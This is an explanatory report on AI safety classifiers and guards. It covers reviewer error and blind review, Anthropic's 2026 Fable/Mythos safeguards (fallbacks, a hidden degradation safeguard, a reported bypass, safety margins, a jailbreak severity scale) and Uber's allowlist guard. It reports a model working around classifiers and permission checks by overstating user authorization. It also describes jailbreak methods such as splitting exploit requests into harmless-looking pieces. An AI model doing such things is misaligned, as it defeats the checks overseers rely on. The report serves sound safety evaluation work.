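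Even rare reviewer errors matter when most blocks are false. Suppose each reviewer misjudges 5% of both harmful and legitimate requests. Reviewers would then uphold 50 of the 1,000 false blocks and 90 of the 95 correct ones. If the service suspended accounts after a single review, more than a third of the suspended users would have done nothing wrong.

Having a second reviewer check the 140 upheld blocks would take about nine hours a day. If the two reviewers' errors were independent, only two or three false blocks would remain after both checks, although four or five more harmful requests would be wrongly allowed. In practice, both reviewers tend to misjudge the same ambiguous messages, so the gain would be smaller. A second review makes most sense before suspending a user or calling the police, because a mistake then harms the user more than losing one answer would.

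### Reviewers who follow the machine

Reviewers may also agree with the guard simply because they know its decision. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 27 radiologists, who classified breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

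The size of the effect may differ for chat messages, because judging them is a different task from reading X-rays. If reviewers of flagged conversations have a similar bias, it also corrupts the guard's training. A reviewer who upholds a false block because the guard's confidence seemed high wrongly labels the message "harmful", and the next version of the guard learns to repeat the mistake.

The usual remedy is blind review. The reviewer sees the conversation and the rule, but not the guard's decision, score or explanation, and records a verdict. The software then reveals the guard's decision, and a second person settles any disagreement.

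If the queue contains only blocked requests, reviewers can infer the guard's decision even when it is hidden, so the queue must also include allowed requests. These should preferably have scored just below the blocking threshold, because reviewers could easily tell that an obviously harmless request, such as a question about delivery times, was filler. Reviewing the allowed requests takes extra time, but the verdicts also help estimate how many harmful requests the guard misses.

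Adding harmful cases with known answers to the review queue can keep reviewers alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers may also overlook harmful messages when they are rare, and the known cases let the company measure how often this happens.

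Blind review also has a drawback. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of giving AI advice to 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. In a review queue, some reviewers would therefore stick with a mistaken first impression even when the guard had correctly identified a danger. Sending disagreements to a second person reduces this risk. For urgent threats, a company may reasonably show the alert immediately and save blind review for the samples it uses to measure accuracy and train the guard.

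### When the customer reviews its own users

Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer's own staff review the alerts. Anthropic says human review still helps confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but many customers told it that their own employees had to do the review. Some of these customers handle privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, which are subject to strict rules about who may read them. CX Today also considers the choice of reviewer important for companies that hold non-public information.

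A customer's reviewers also have context that Anthropic lacks. If an alert concerns a bank employee probing the bank's network for weaknesses, the bank can check whether that is the employee's job. Anthropic's reviewers would see only the conversation and might suspend a legitimate security test.

The main objection is that a customer reviewing its own users has an interest in the result. A manager may not want to investigate a productive employee, and a company that finds serious misuse may prefer to keep it quiet. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify what happens if a customer ignores an alert, or whether customers report their verdicts to Anthropic. Without those verdicts, Anthropic can't calculate the precision of its alerts or use the mistakes to improve them.

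A customer can answer part of the objection by sending the alerts to a compliance team outside the user's department and having an external auditor check a sample of closed cases. Those steps protect against a manager who ignores misuse, but they don't help if the company's leadership approves of it. In that case, the provider would need to be able to act on the most serious alerts itself, as OpenAI can under Private Safety Processing.

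## June to November 2026: the safeguards on Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which came with classifiers for dangerous subjects. Claude Mythos 5 ran without the cybersecurity safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend critical software. Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards four times in the next twelve weeks, in response to users' complaints, a government order and its own work on the classifiers.

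### Fallback to a weaker model

When one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a request, a less capable model answers it and the user sees a notice. At launch the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model. Anthropic's launch announcement lists three subjects that trigger the fallback: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Fable's answers.

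Falling back to a weaker model works well when the danger comes from abilities that only the stronger model has. Attackers lose access to those abilities, but honest users still get a decent answer. Because each false block does less harm, the company can tolerate more of them and set a lower threshold for blocking. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and conceded that its safeguards were stricter than ideal.

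Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of requests that its January system refused, because a session contains many requests. If flags were spread randomly across requests, a 5% session rate would mean that about 0.26% of requests were flagged in sessions of 20 requests, or about 0.05% in sessions of 100. In practice, flags cluster by profession, so a biologist might see them daily and a novelist never. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told the magazine CSO that Fable 5 rerouted his routine work on detecting and investigating break-ins.

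Even with the fallbacks, Fable 5 led the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It scored four points more than second-place Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The evidence on robustness resembled that for earlier classifiers. Participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, fewer than the 1,736 hours that produced the same result for the January system. Expert testers again got further, and the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short first test. Another tester found that Fable 5 did not comply with any single harmful request about cyberattacks, even when the request used any of 30 public jailbreak techniques, though attackers who adapt to the classifiers would be a harder test.

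### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 had another safeguard that the launch announcement does not mention. *Behold Mythos!* describes how the model gave worse answers to requests about building advanced AI, and that users got no notice. Anthropic said this affected about 0.03% of traffic, or roughly 300 requests per million.

Anthropic hid this safeguard because a visible one is easier to probe. Someone who gets a notice after every block can alter the request until the notices stop. Without notices, they have to infer from the quality of the answer whether the safeguard triggered, which is slower and less certain. Hiding the safeguard is least effective against its most likely targets, companies that build AI models, because they have the staff and test sets to compare Fable's answers with those of other models and could find where Fable's are weaker.

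Critics objected that secret degradation undermines trust in the model's other answers. A programmer who gets bad advice about training a model can't tell whether Fable made an ordinary error or the safeguard deliberately weakened the answer. If the safeguard misjudged the request, the programmer has no reason to appeal or try another model, and may build on the bad advice. Anthropic also learns less about these misjudged requests, because users can't report what they don't notice. Outside researchers who test Fable on AI development would also underestimate its abilities without knowing why.

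Anthropic reversed the policy within days. By June 12, after a backlash against "silent degradation", it was telling users when this safeguard triggered, according to the site Tech Defused. Anthropic now charges for such blocks in the API, which discourages probing without deceiving anyone.

### Export controls after a reported bypass

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and, as Tom's Hardware noted, Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

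The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic argued that this gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

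These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about the technique, which might also have worked on flaws that only Fable can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, but its account doesn't mention anyone trying it on harder targets. Anthropic also says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and considered both extraordinarily strong.

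Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the behavior described in the report. The classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic expects any answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker would need. That figure covers only this one known technique. Variants may get through more than 1% of the time, since retraining worked much less well on altered versions of an attack in the 2024 tests of rapid response.

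The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how many. If the reported behavior was ordinary defensive work, as Anthropic argued, the company accepted these extra false blocks mainly to convince the government that it had closed the gap.

On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce. As part of its response, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to share fixes for serious jailbreaks so the testers could check them.

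Some users thought the model had come back less capable. The blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmark company needed a day to discover that the model was the same but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A notice about each fallback evidently wasn't enough for users to work this out themselves.

### The safety margin

Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as a minor jailbreak because it reached only into the safety margin, a range of requests that the classifier blocks on purpose even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic creates this margin by setting the score threshold for blocking lower than it would need to be if nobody tried to disguise a request.

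In the table's invented example, a disguise lowers every score by 0.15. An exploit is a program that uses a vulnerability to attack.

| Request | Plain score | Disguised score | Threshold 0.60, no margin | Threshold 0.40, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a known bug | 0.20 | 0.05 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Look for a common vulnerability | 0.50 | 0.35 | Allowed | Blocked, unless disguised |
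| Write an exploit | 0.70 | 0.55 | Blocked, unless disguised | Blocked |

With the margin, a disguise that would otherwise get the attacker an exploit gets only a search for common vulnerabilities, which other tools can do anyway. The drawback is that the classifier now blocks honest users' plain requests for that search.

Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. A margin works best against disguises that lower the score only a little. If a technique makes a request for an exploit look like a request for a recipe, the score falls close to zero and no usable threshold will catch it. Among jailbreaks that get past the margin, Anthropic distinguishes narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful behavior, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviors.

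### Four categories of cyber use

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity work its classifiers should and should not stop. Much of this work is dual use, meaning attackers and defenders both need it.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
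| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities, responding to break-ins, analyzing malware | Allow |

By Anthropic's own definitions, the break-in investigations that Lee saw rerouted in June were benign, so the classifier was making mistakes.

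Whether a high-risk request is legitimate depends on who is asking and whether the network's owner has agreed. A guard that reads only the conversation can't check either, and a criminal can claim to have permission. Anthropic therefore checks people's identity and work in advance and gives approved users a model with fewer safeguards.

The boundary between high and low risk also changes over time. Once several widely available models can find a certain kind of vulnerability, Anthropic considers it better to let Fable find and fix it too, because defenders gain more from the knowledge than attackers do. The boundary needs regular updates, since a classifier trained on last year's version would keep blocking work that no longer adds much risk.

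### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The June dispute was partly about how serious the bypass was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It uses four criteria to rate jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

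| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Results at the level of an expert, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | Works on one vulnerability | Works on many kinds of target and task |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Took months of specialist work, or the finder kept it secret | Already public |

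The four scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors may raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already produced something very dangerous, if no quick fix exists, or if another open problem makes the jailbreak worse. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that was made public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. Breadth would have been zero if the technique worked only on this vulnerability, and discoverability would have been zero if the finder kept the technique secret. The sum might then have been modest, but assessors could still have raised the level, because Anthropic allows this for critical, hard-to-find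 vulnerabilities in widely deployed software.

A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell today would be rated CJS-0, even if the technique were public and worked the first time, because every scanner already detects the vulnerability and the jailbreak adds no capability. The same jailbreak would have been rated higher before scanners could detect Log4Shell.

By this logic, Anthropic's own tests would put the Amazon bypass at or near CJS-0, which reveals a weakness in the draft. A researcher may demonstrate a jailbreak on an easy or well-known vulnerability because that is safer. If assessors look only at the demonstration, they will score it zero without considering how broadly the technique works. Assessors should test the technique on harder targets before scoring the capability gain.

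The scale also compares each jailbreak with what other companies' models can do, so one developer's poor safeguards lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks on everyone else's models. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak, since fixing it achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But it would be a poor way to judge whether the industry's safeguards are good enough.

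For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to start countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity, and to have a team watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also opened a program on HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

### August: new rules for biology

Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. Anthropic decided that this was no longer enough for Fable 5, partly because the model had become good at practical laboratory science. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy depends on such predictions, but they might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

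At first, Fable 5's safeguards sent almost all biology requests to a weaker model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that this became a running joke, and one observer said that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made". It was a practical problem for some users, because a harmless request could trigger the safeguards and stop a session mid-task.

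On August 7 Anthropic announced a retrained classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, describing harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the draft, and the team then retrained and tested the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across Anthropic's products.

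Fable 5 could now answer most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, and help doctors and nurses with more of their clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists could not use Fable for much of their research. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. A classifier given only a question about isolating those components can't easily distinguish a drug developer from a poisoner. Researchers can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program for access to models with more permissive biology safeguards.

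The 85% reduction covers both correct and mistaken fallbacks, so it reveals almost nothing about how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Suppose the old classifier sent 10,000 biology requests a day to the weaker model, of which 20 were dangerous, and the new one sends 1,500. Those 1,500 might include all 20 dangerous requests or only 10, and the reduction would be 85% either way. In the second case, the new classifier would miss half of the dangerous requests that the old one caught.

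Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no rate. Since the old classifier blocked nearly everything about biology, it probably missed very little, and any narrower classifier is likely to miss somewhat more. The update may well be worthwhile, but outsiders would need to know how much more the new classifier misses to judge that.

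### September: Fable 5.1 and fewer cyber blocks

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. It expected Claude Code users to see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than under the previous Fable 5 safeguards, according to iClarified's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). The change addressed a common complaint among developers. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

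Part of the reduction comes from a change in the rules. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new models, Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the code that programmers write. The safeguards still block searches in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Defenders normally have a program's source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The new classifier also triggers less often on plainly defensive work, such as fixing known vulnerabilities.

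The 60% figure also depends on the baseline. The July classifier had increased false blocks in coding, so some of the improvement may only have reversed that increase. For example, if the July classifier had raised interventions from 10 to 15 per 100 sessions, a 60% cut would reduce them to six, which is 40% below the launch level. Anthropic expects significantly fewer false blocks than at launch, but still more than with Opus 5.

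When the security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1, its automated attacker got the model to identify known vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Similar behavior had led to export controls in June, but Anthropic did not count this as a failure because its rule on source code now permits both.

Despite the looser rules, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model had become more dangerous. In a test on vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote a complete exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. Mythos 5.1's safeguards were off, so the result shows what an attacker could gain if the safeguards missed a harmful request. With its safeguards on, Fable 5.1 performs about as well on cyber tasks as Opus 4.8, which answers nearly all of those tasks.

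Comparing the two versions also gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards hinder ordinary users. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model, but Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks carried out through typed commands. According to paddo, Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards triggering on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If each fallback halved the chance of completing a task that Mythos would have completed, the safeguards would have interfered with about a tenth of those tasks. That is far more than "under 5% of sessions" suggests, perhaps because these tasks are long and look more like hacking than most conversations do.

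Outside testers had little success against Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, its testers got an exploit by dividing the work into harmless-looking pieces and having a less capable model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. Gray Swan's attacker tried to get useful information on 200 harmful or dual-use questions and succeeded on two, both dual-use. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in an internal test that let an automated attacker make 400 calls and go back to an earlier point after a block.

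A fallback adds a second model that attackers can target. According to paddo, every successful attack in the system card's attack tests ran on the fallback model. A company that uses fallbacks therefore has to test the fallback model as thoroughly as the main one, even though the fallback is weaker and can do less damage.

The task agent can also get around a guard without any attacker. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Anthropic reports that this occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and that the model did it to finish the user's task. Even so, any guard is less reliable if the model will work around it to finish a task.

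### The missing miss rates

Anthropic's figures can't be combined into a single history of Fable's accuracy, because they measure different things and none of them separates false blocks from correct ones. The launch figure counts sessions with any fallback, the August figure counts only biology fallbacks, and the September figure counts cyber interventions per session in one product.

There is less published evidence on misses. The July evidence covers the block rate for a single technique, and the August evidence is only an assurance that the classifier still generally triggers. The September system card includes a test of recall, the share of harmful examples that the classifier flags, and Fable 5.1 reached the top of the scale. That result rules out a large increase in misses on examples like those in the test. It can't reveal a smaller increase on harder cases, because a test that a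 classifier passes almost perfectly can't distinguish a good classifier from a slightly better one.

The most useful figure would be the miss rate on real traffic before and after each change. Anthropic could estimate it by running the old and new classifiers on a labeled sample of the conversations it already stores, including allowed ones. It might reasonably withhold the results for each subject, because those would show attackers where to concentrate, but an overall figure would reveal much less.

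### Fable 5.2 and the pause on new releases

Fable 5.2 came out on November 9 with the same division into two versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Anthropic had recently expanded its verification programs, so organizations in security or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2. In June, Mythos 5 had been available only to Glasswing partners.

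Three weeks later, Anthropic stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that chief executive Dario Amodei had announced the pause in an essay, so that safety and security measures could keep up with AI development. General release will wait until the company has better filters against misuse. Amodei also disclosed a delay in training in the essay, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

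*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes principles for legislation, including required testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They could compare miss rates that the company doesn't want to publish, if their access includes the classifiers and the stored traffic.

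The pause reverses Anthropic's approach to Fable 5. In August, the company defended releasing the model behind a very broad biology classifier, arguing that waiting for a better one would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. A broad classifier mostly burdens biologists and security professionals, whose work it interrupts, and still leaves the public exposed to whatever it misses. A delay inconveniences all users but avoids those misses while it lasts.

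## October 2026: Uber's guard for customer-facing agents

Claude Fable answers questions on almost any subject, so Anthropic's guards screen for the few that are dangerous. An agent that serves a company's customers usually has one job, and describing that job may be easier than listing everything that could go wrong. Uber built a guard for its agents based on this idea. *Persona Guardrail* describes how the guard works, how it performed on a new benchmark and how Uber updates it.

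### Listing what the agent is for

An agent can embarrass a company or waste its money even when no one asks for anything dangerous. In January 2024, TIME reported that a customer had persuaded the delivery firm DPD's chatbot to swear at him and write a poem about how useless it was. In March 2026, the restaurant chain Chipotle restricted its support agent after someone showed it answering programming questions. CX Foundation (2026) called this a minor embarrassment, but noted that Chipotle had risked high computing costs from irrelevant conversations.

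Off-topic answers can do more harm in regulated work. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that should only explain how to use a clinical research platform. Recommending a treatment may break the rules even if the advice is correct. A filter for harmful content would probably allow both the treatment advice and the programming answers.

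Uber therefore writes an allowlist for each agent, which describes in plain language the requests the agent should handle and the replies it should give. A blocklist describes what to reject. For the online shop's support agent, the allowlist might include tracking and canceling orders, and the blocklist might include attempts to see another customer's data. A language model compares each message with the lists and answers "allow" or "block". Teams can choose to let harmless off-topic questions through.

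A language model drafts the first allowlist by reading the agent's code, instructions and tools and inferring what the agent is for. The guard then runs in shadow mode, and Uber adds legitimate requests that the list missed.

The idea also works on a small scale. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public database. Its guard allows a short list of subjects, such as data formats and validation reports, and blocks sales pitches and job applications before the assistant uses any computing power on them.

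### Five versions of the guard

Uber found no public benchmark that labeled whether a request was part of an agent's job, so it built one called PAGE, with 2,180 messages. Each message is sent to or written by one of four fictional agents, which handle office email and files, the chat program Slack, banking, and travel. The hardest off-topic messages are sensible requests sent to the wrong agent, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking agent.

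The main comparison uses 2,000 messages, of which the guard should allow 1,004 and block 996. It leaves out another 180 that mix a legitimate request with a forbidden one.

| What the guard receives | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Off-topic messages caught | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist | 93.2% | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
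| Allowlist after one revision | 95.9% | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist only | 71.2% | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Revised allowlist and blocklist | 94.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

A general description was enough to catch most attacks, because an order to ignore all instructions looks suspicious whatever the agent's job is. The allowlist helped mainly with off-topic messages. The researchers later read through the guard's mistakes and reworded the entries that had caused them. The guard then caught more off-topic messages without wrongly blocking more messages.

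The blocklist alone missed 85% of off-topic messages because it describes attacks, and a polite request to book a hotel doesn't resemble one. Uber could add hotel bookings to the bank's blocklist, but nobody can list every request that falls outside the purpose of a bank's agent.

Error rates varied between agents, which the averages don't show. With the revised allowlist, the guard wrongly blocked 0.8% of legitimate travel messages and 6.4% of legitimate banking messages. It also blocked 92% of the 180 mixed messages. Blocking the whole message is sensible when someone attaches an attack to a real request, but a customer who asked about an order and added a question about the weather might get no answer to either.

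### Why adding a blocklist increased false blocks

Adding the blocklist to the revised allowlist caught 27 more of the 996 forbidden messages but blocked 46 more of the 1,004 legitimate ones. Uber warns that overlapping lists give the classifier conflicting evidence. For example, a bank's allowlist permits transfers, while its blocklist forbids transfers to unauthorized accounts. A customer's request to pay a new landlord could seem to match both.

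The counts support this explanation. The guard made 87 false blocks with the blocklist alone and 82 with both lists, so the blocklist's entries probably caused most of the 82.

On PAGE, the extra false blocks lowered accuracy by only one percentage point, because half the messages should be blocked. In ordinary traffic, the share is much smaller. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and should block 1% of them. At the benchmark's rates, adding the blocklist would stop about 270 more forbidden requests and wrongly block about 45,000 more legitimate ones, or roughly 170 for each additional forbidden request stopped.

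Uber nevertheless uses a blocklist in production. All its agents share a list of common attack patterns, so when someone finds a new attack on one agent, a single entry can protect the rest. Uber also looks for entries that overlap with an agent's allowlist and decides which should apply. This check may prevent many of the false blocks seen on PAGE, but Uber has not published production results with and without the shared list.

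### Testing the revision on new messages

The 95.9% comes from the same messages whose errors guided the revision, so the new wording might fit only those messages. An appendix to *Persona Guardrail* reports a check for this, in which the researchers revised the allowlist using errors from one part of the benchmark and tested it on another.

| Division | Original allowlist | After one revision | After two revisions |
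|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves | 92.4% | 96.0% | not tested |
| Three thirds | 91.9% | 96.1% | 96.7% |

The first revision clearly helped, since chance would rarely produce a gap of 3.6 points between halves of about 1,000 messages. The second revision's gain of 0.6 points is too small to distinguish from chance. Its false-block rate was also higher, at 3.9% compared with 2.7%, but the difference is only about four messages.

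The parts of the benchmark are not fully independent. Language models and templates produced most of it, and about 17% of the messages in its main collection repeat others. Uber had to use templates for the attacks because the language model that wrote many of the other messages refused to write them. A guard revised on one half may therefore be tested on very similar messages in the other.

A more serious problem is that the labels come from the same allowlist that the guard enforces. If the list omits a legitimate kind of request, blocking that request can't count as a false block in the benchmark. Such omissions are the main weakness of an allowlist. Uber itself warns that a guard with only an allowlist often blocks too much, because nobody can anticipate everything customers will legitimately ask. PAGE provides good evidence that the guard can apply a written list, but little evidence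 about whether the list is complete.

### Answers in under 100 milliseconds

Uber's guard runs as a blocking check on both the request and the reply, so any delay adds to the customer's wait. Uber wanted at least 90% of guard calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. In its tests, models on OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers could not do this consistently, partly because sending the text there and back took time. Uber instead runs an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on its own hardware. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it is much faster than its size suggests.

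A language model first reads the prompt, processing many tokens at once, and then writes its answer one token at a time, so long answers are slow. Uber's guard writes a single token, meaning "allow" or "block", so it spends nearly all its time reading the prompt.

About 93% of the text the guard receives is fixed instructions and policy. The server processes this text once, stores the intermediate results and reuses them for later calls, so in a typical 1,000-token prompt the model would have only about 70 new tokens to process. The fixed text has to come first because the results for each token depend on all the tokens before it.

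Uber tested one processor at loads of 5 to 50 calls per second. Half the calls finished within about 25 milliseconds and 90% within about 61, even at the highest load. The slowest 1% took longer than 100 milliseconds once the load reached 30 calls per second. These times exclude the network and the rest of the application, and each exchange needs two calls.

Uber also saves time because each call identifies the agent, which determines the lists the system uses. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a guard that has to find the relevant policy itself. That guard takes 58 milliseconds on average to classify a text, but 240 if it has to choose the policy first.

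Uber accepted more missed attacks in return for shorter waits and fewer false blocks. In a comparison of models for one of its agents, the chosen model allowed 15% of a general set of attacks, while a slower model allowed 7%. The slower model took 150 milliseconds on a typical call, compared with 95 for the chosen model under that test's conditions, and blocked slightly more legitimate requests. The fastest model took 81 milliseconds but blocked between a third and a half of legitimate requests.

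### One update, step by step

Uber improves the guard mainly by editing its lists, which avoids many of the dangers of retraining. It also requires a person to approve every change that goes live, whereas the software that Ming and colleagues describe deploys a retrained guard once its scores are high enough.

Suppose the online shop follows Uber's process and has just started selling gift cards. Nobody has updated the allowlist, so the guard blocks customers' questions about their gift card balances.

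1. **Telemetry.** The logs show that the support agent's block rate has risen since the launch. Staff investigate, but the rise never changes the policy automatically.
2. **Separating the examples.** Staff use some of the blocked messages to work out a change and keep others for testing. Near-duplicates and messages from the same attack campaign stay together, so that the test doesn't contain reworded versions of the examples behind the change.
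3. **Drafting.** Staff copy the active policy and edit only the copy. Software groups the errors and proposes a new entry, "check the balance of a gift card". It can't change labels, approve its own proposal or alter the active policy.
4. **Offline tests.** The draft has to pass on three held-out sets: clear cases that the guard must always get right, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and samples of real traffic. The second set might reveal that the new entry also admits people who are guessing other customers' card numbers.
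5. **Human sign-off.** An independent reviewer approves or rejects the draft.
6. **Shadow mode.** The draft judges a sample of live traffic while the old policy still makes the decisions. Staff examine the messages on which the two disagree.
7. **Limited enforcement.** The draft starts making real decisions for part of the traffic. Uber doesn't give the share. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) recommends starting new versions of an agent on 1% to 5%.
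8. **Full release or rollback.** If the draft works well, it becomes the active policy. If not, the shop stops the rollout and the old policy stays in force or returns.

Rollback is simple because each policy is a fixed snapshot, separate from the software that runs the model. Editing the draft can't change the version in use, and restoring an old policy doesn't require reinstalling anything. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises testing the rollback before a full release.

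Shadow mode has prevented mistakes elsewhere. Airbnb used it before launching a customer support agent and found that one planned configuration would have blocked too many legitimate messages, according to the summary of a talk at QCon San Francisco (2026). *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a check for suspiciously repetitive text that raised false alarms about star ratings on its first day. The developers fixed the rule that day, and it ran for the next 26 days without an alarm. This suggests the fix worked, but it doesn't show whether the check would catch a real case.

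Shadow mode also can't show how people react to a block. Customers may reword their question, call the help line or give up, and attackers may start probing the new policy. These reactions appear only once the guard starts blocking requests, which is a good reason to begin with a small share of users.

### How Uber settles disputed labels

People can't label every message, so to measure the guard's errors on real traffic, Uber first has a stronger language model judge a sample. This model receives the message and the agent's lists but not the guard's decision. People then review the cases where its judgment differs from the guard's decision, along with some where the two match.

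Suppose the guard and the stronger model judge 10,000 messages and disagree on 200. People read those 200 and find that the guard was wrong on 60 and the stronger model on 140. They also read 490 of the 9,800 messages on which the models agreed, or one in 20, and find two that both models got wrong. Each of those two represents about 20 messages, so the guard made about 60 + 40 = 100 errors, a rate of 1%. Counting every disagreement as a guard error would have given a rate of 2%.

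Reviewers must read some of the cases where the two models agree, because both models use the same lists. If gift cards are missing from the allowlist, both may reject every question about them. A reviewer who checks only whether a message fits the list will make the same mistake, so Uber's developers and security analysts also consider whether a rejected request is legitimate and the list needs to change.

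The same caution applies in shadow mode. The gift-card draft should disagree with the active policy, since it is meant to allow messages that the active policy blocks. A high rate of agreement would mean the change had no effect.

### How much the production figures show

*Persona Guardrail* reports that false blocks in production stay under 1% and false allows under 2%. The paper doesn't give the number of agents, the time period, the number of messages people checked or the margin of error.

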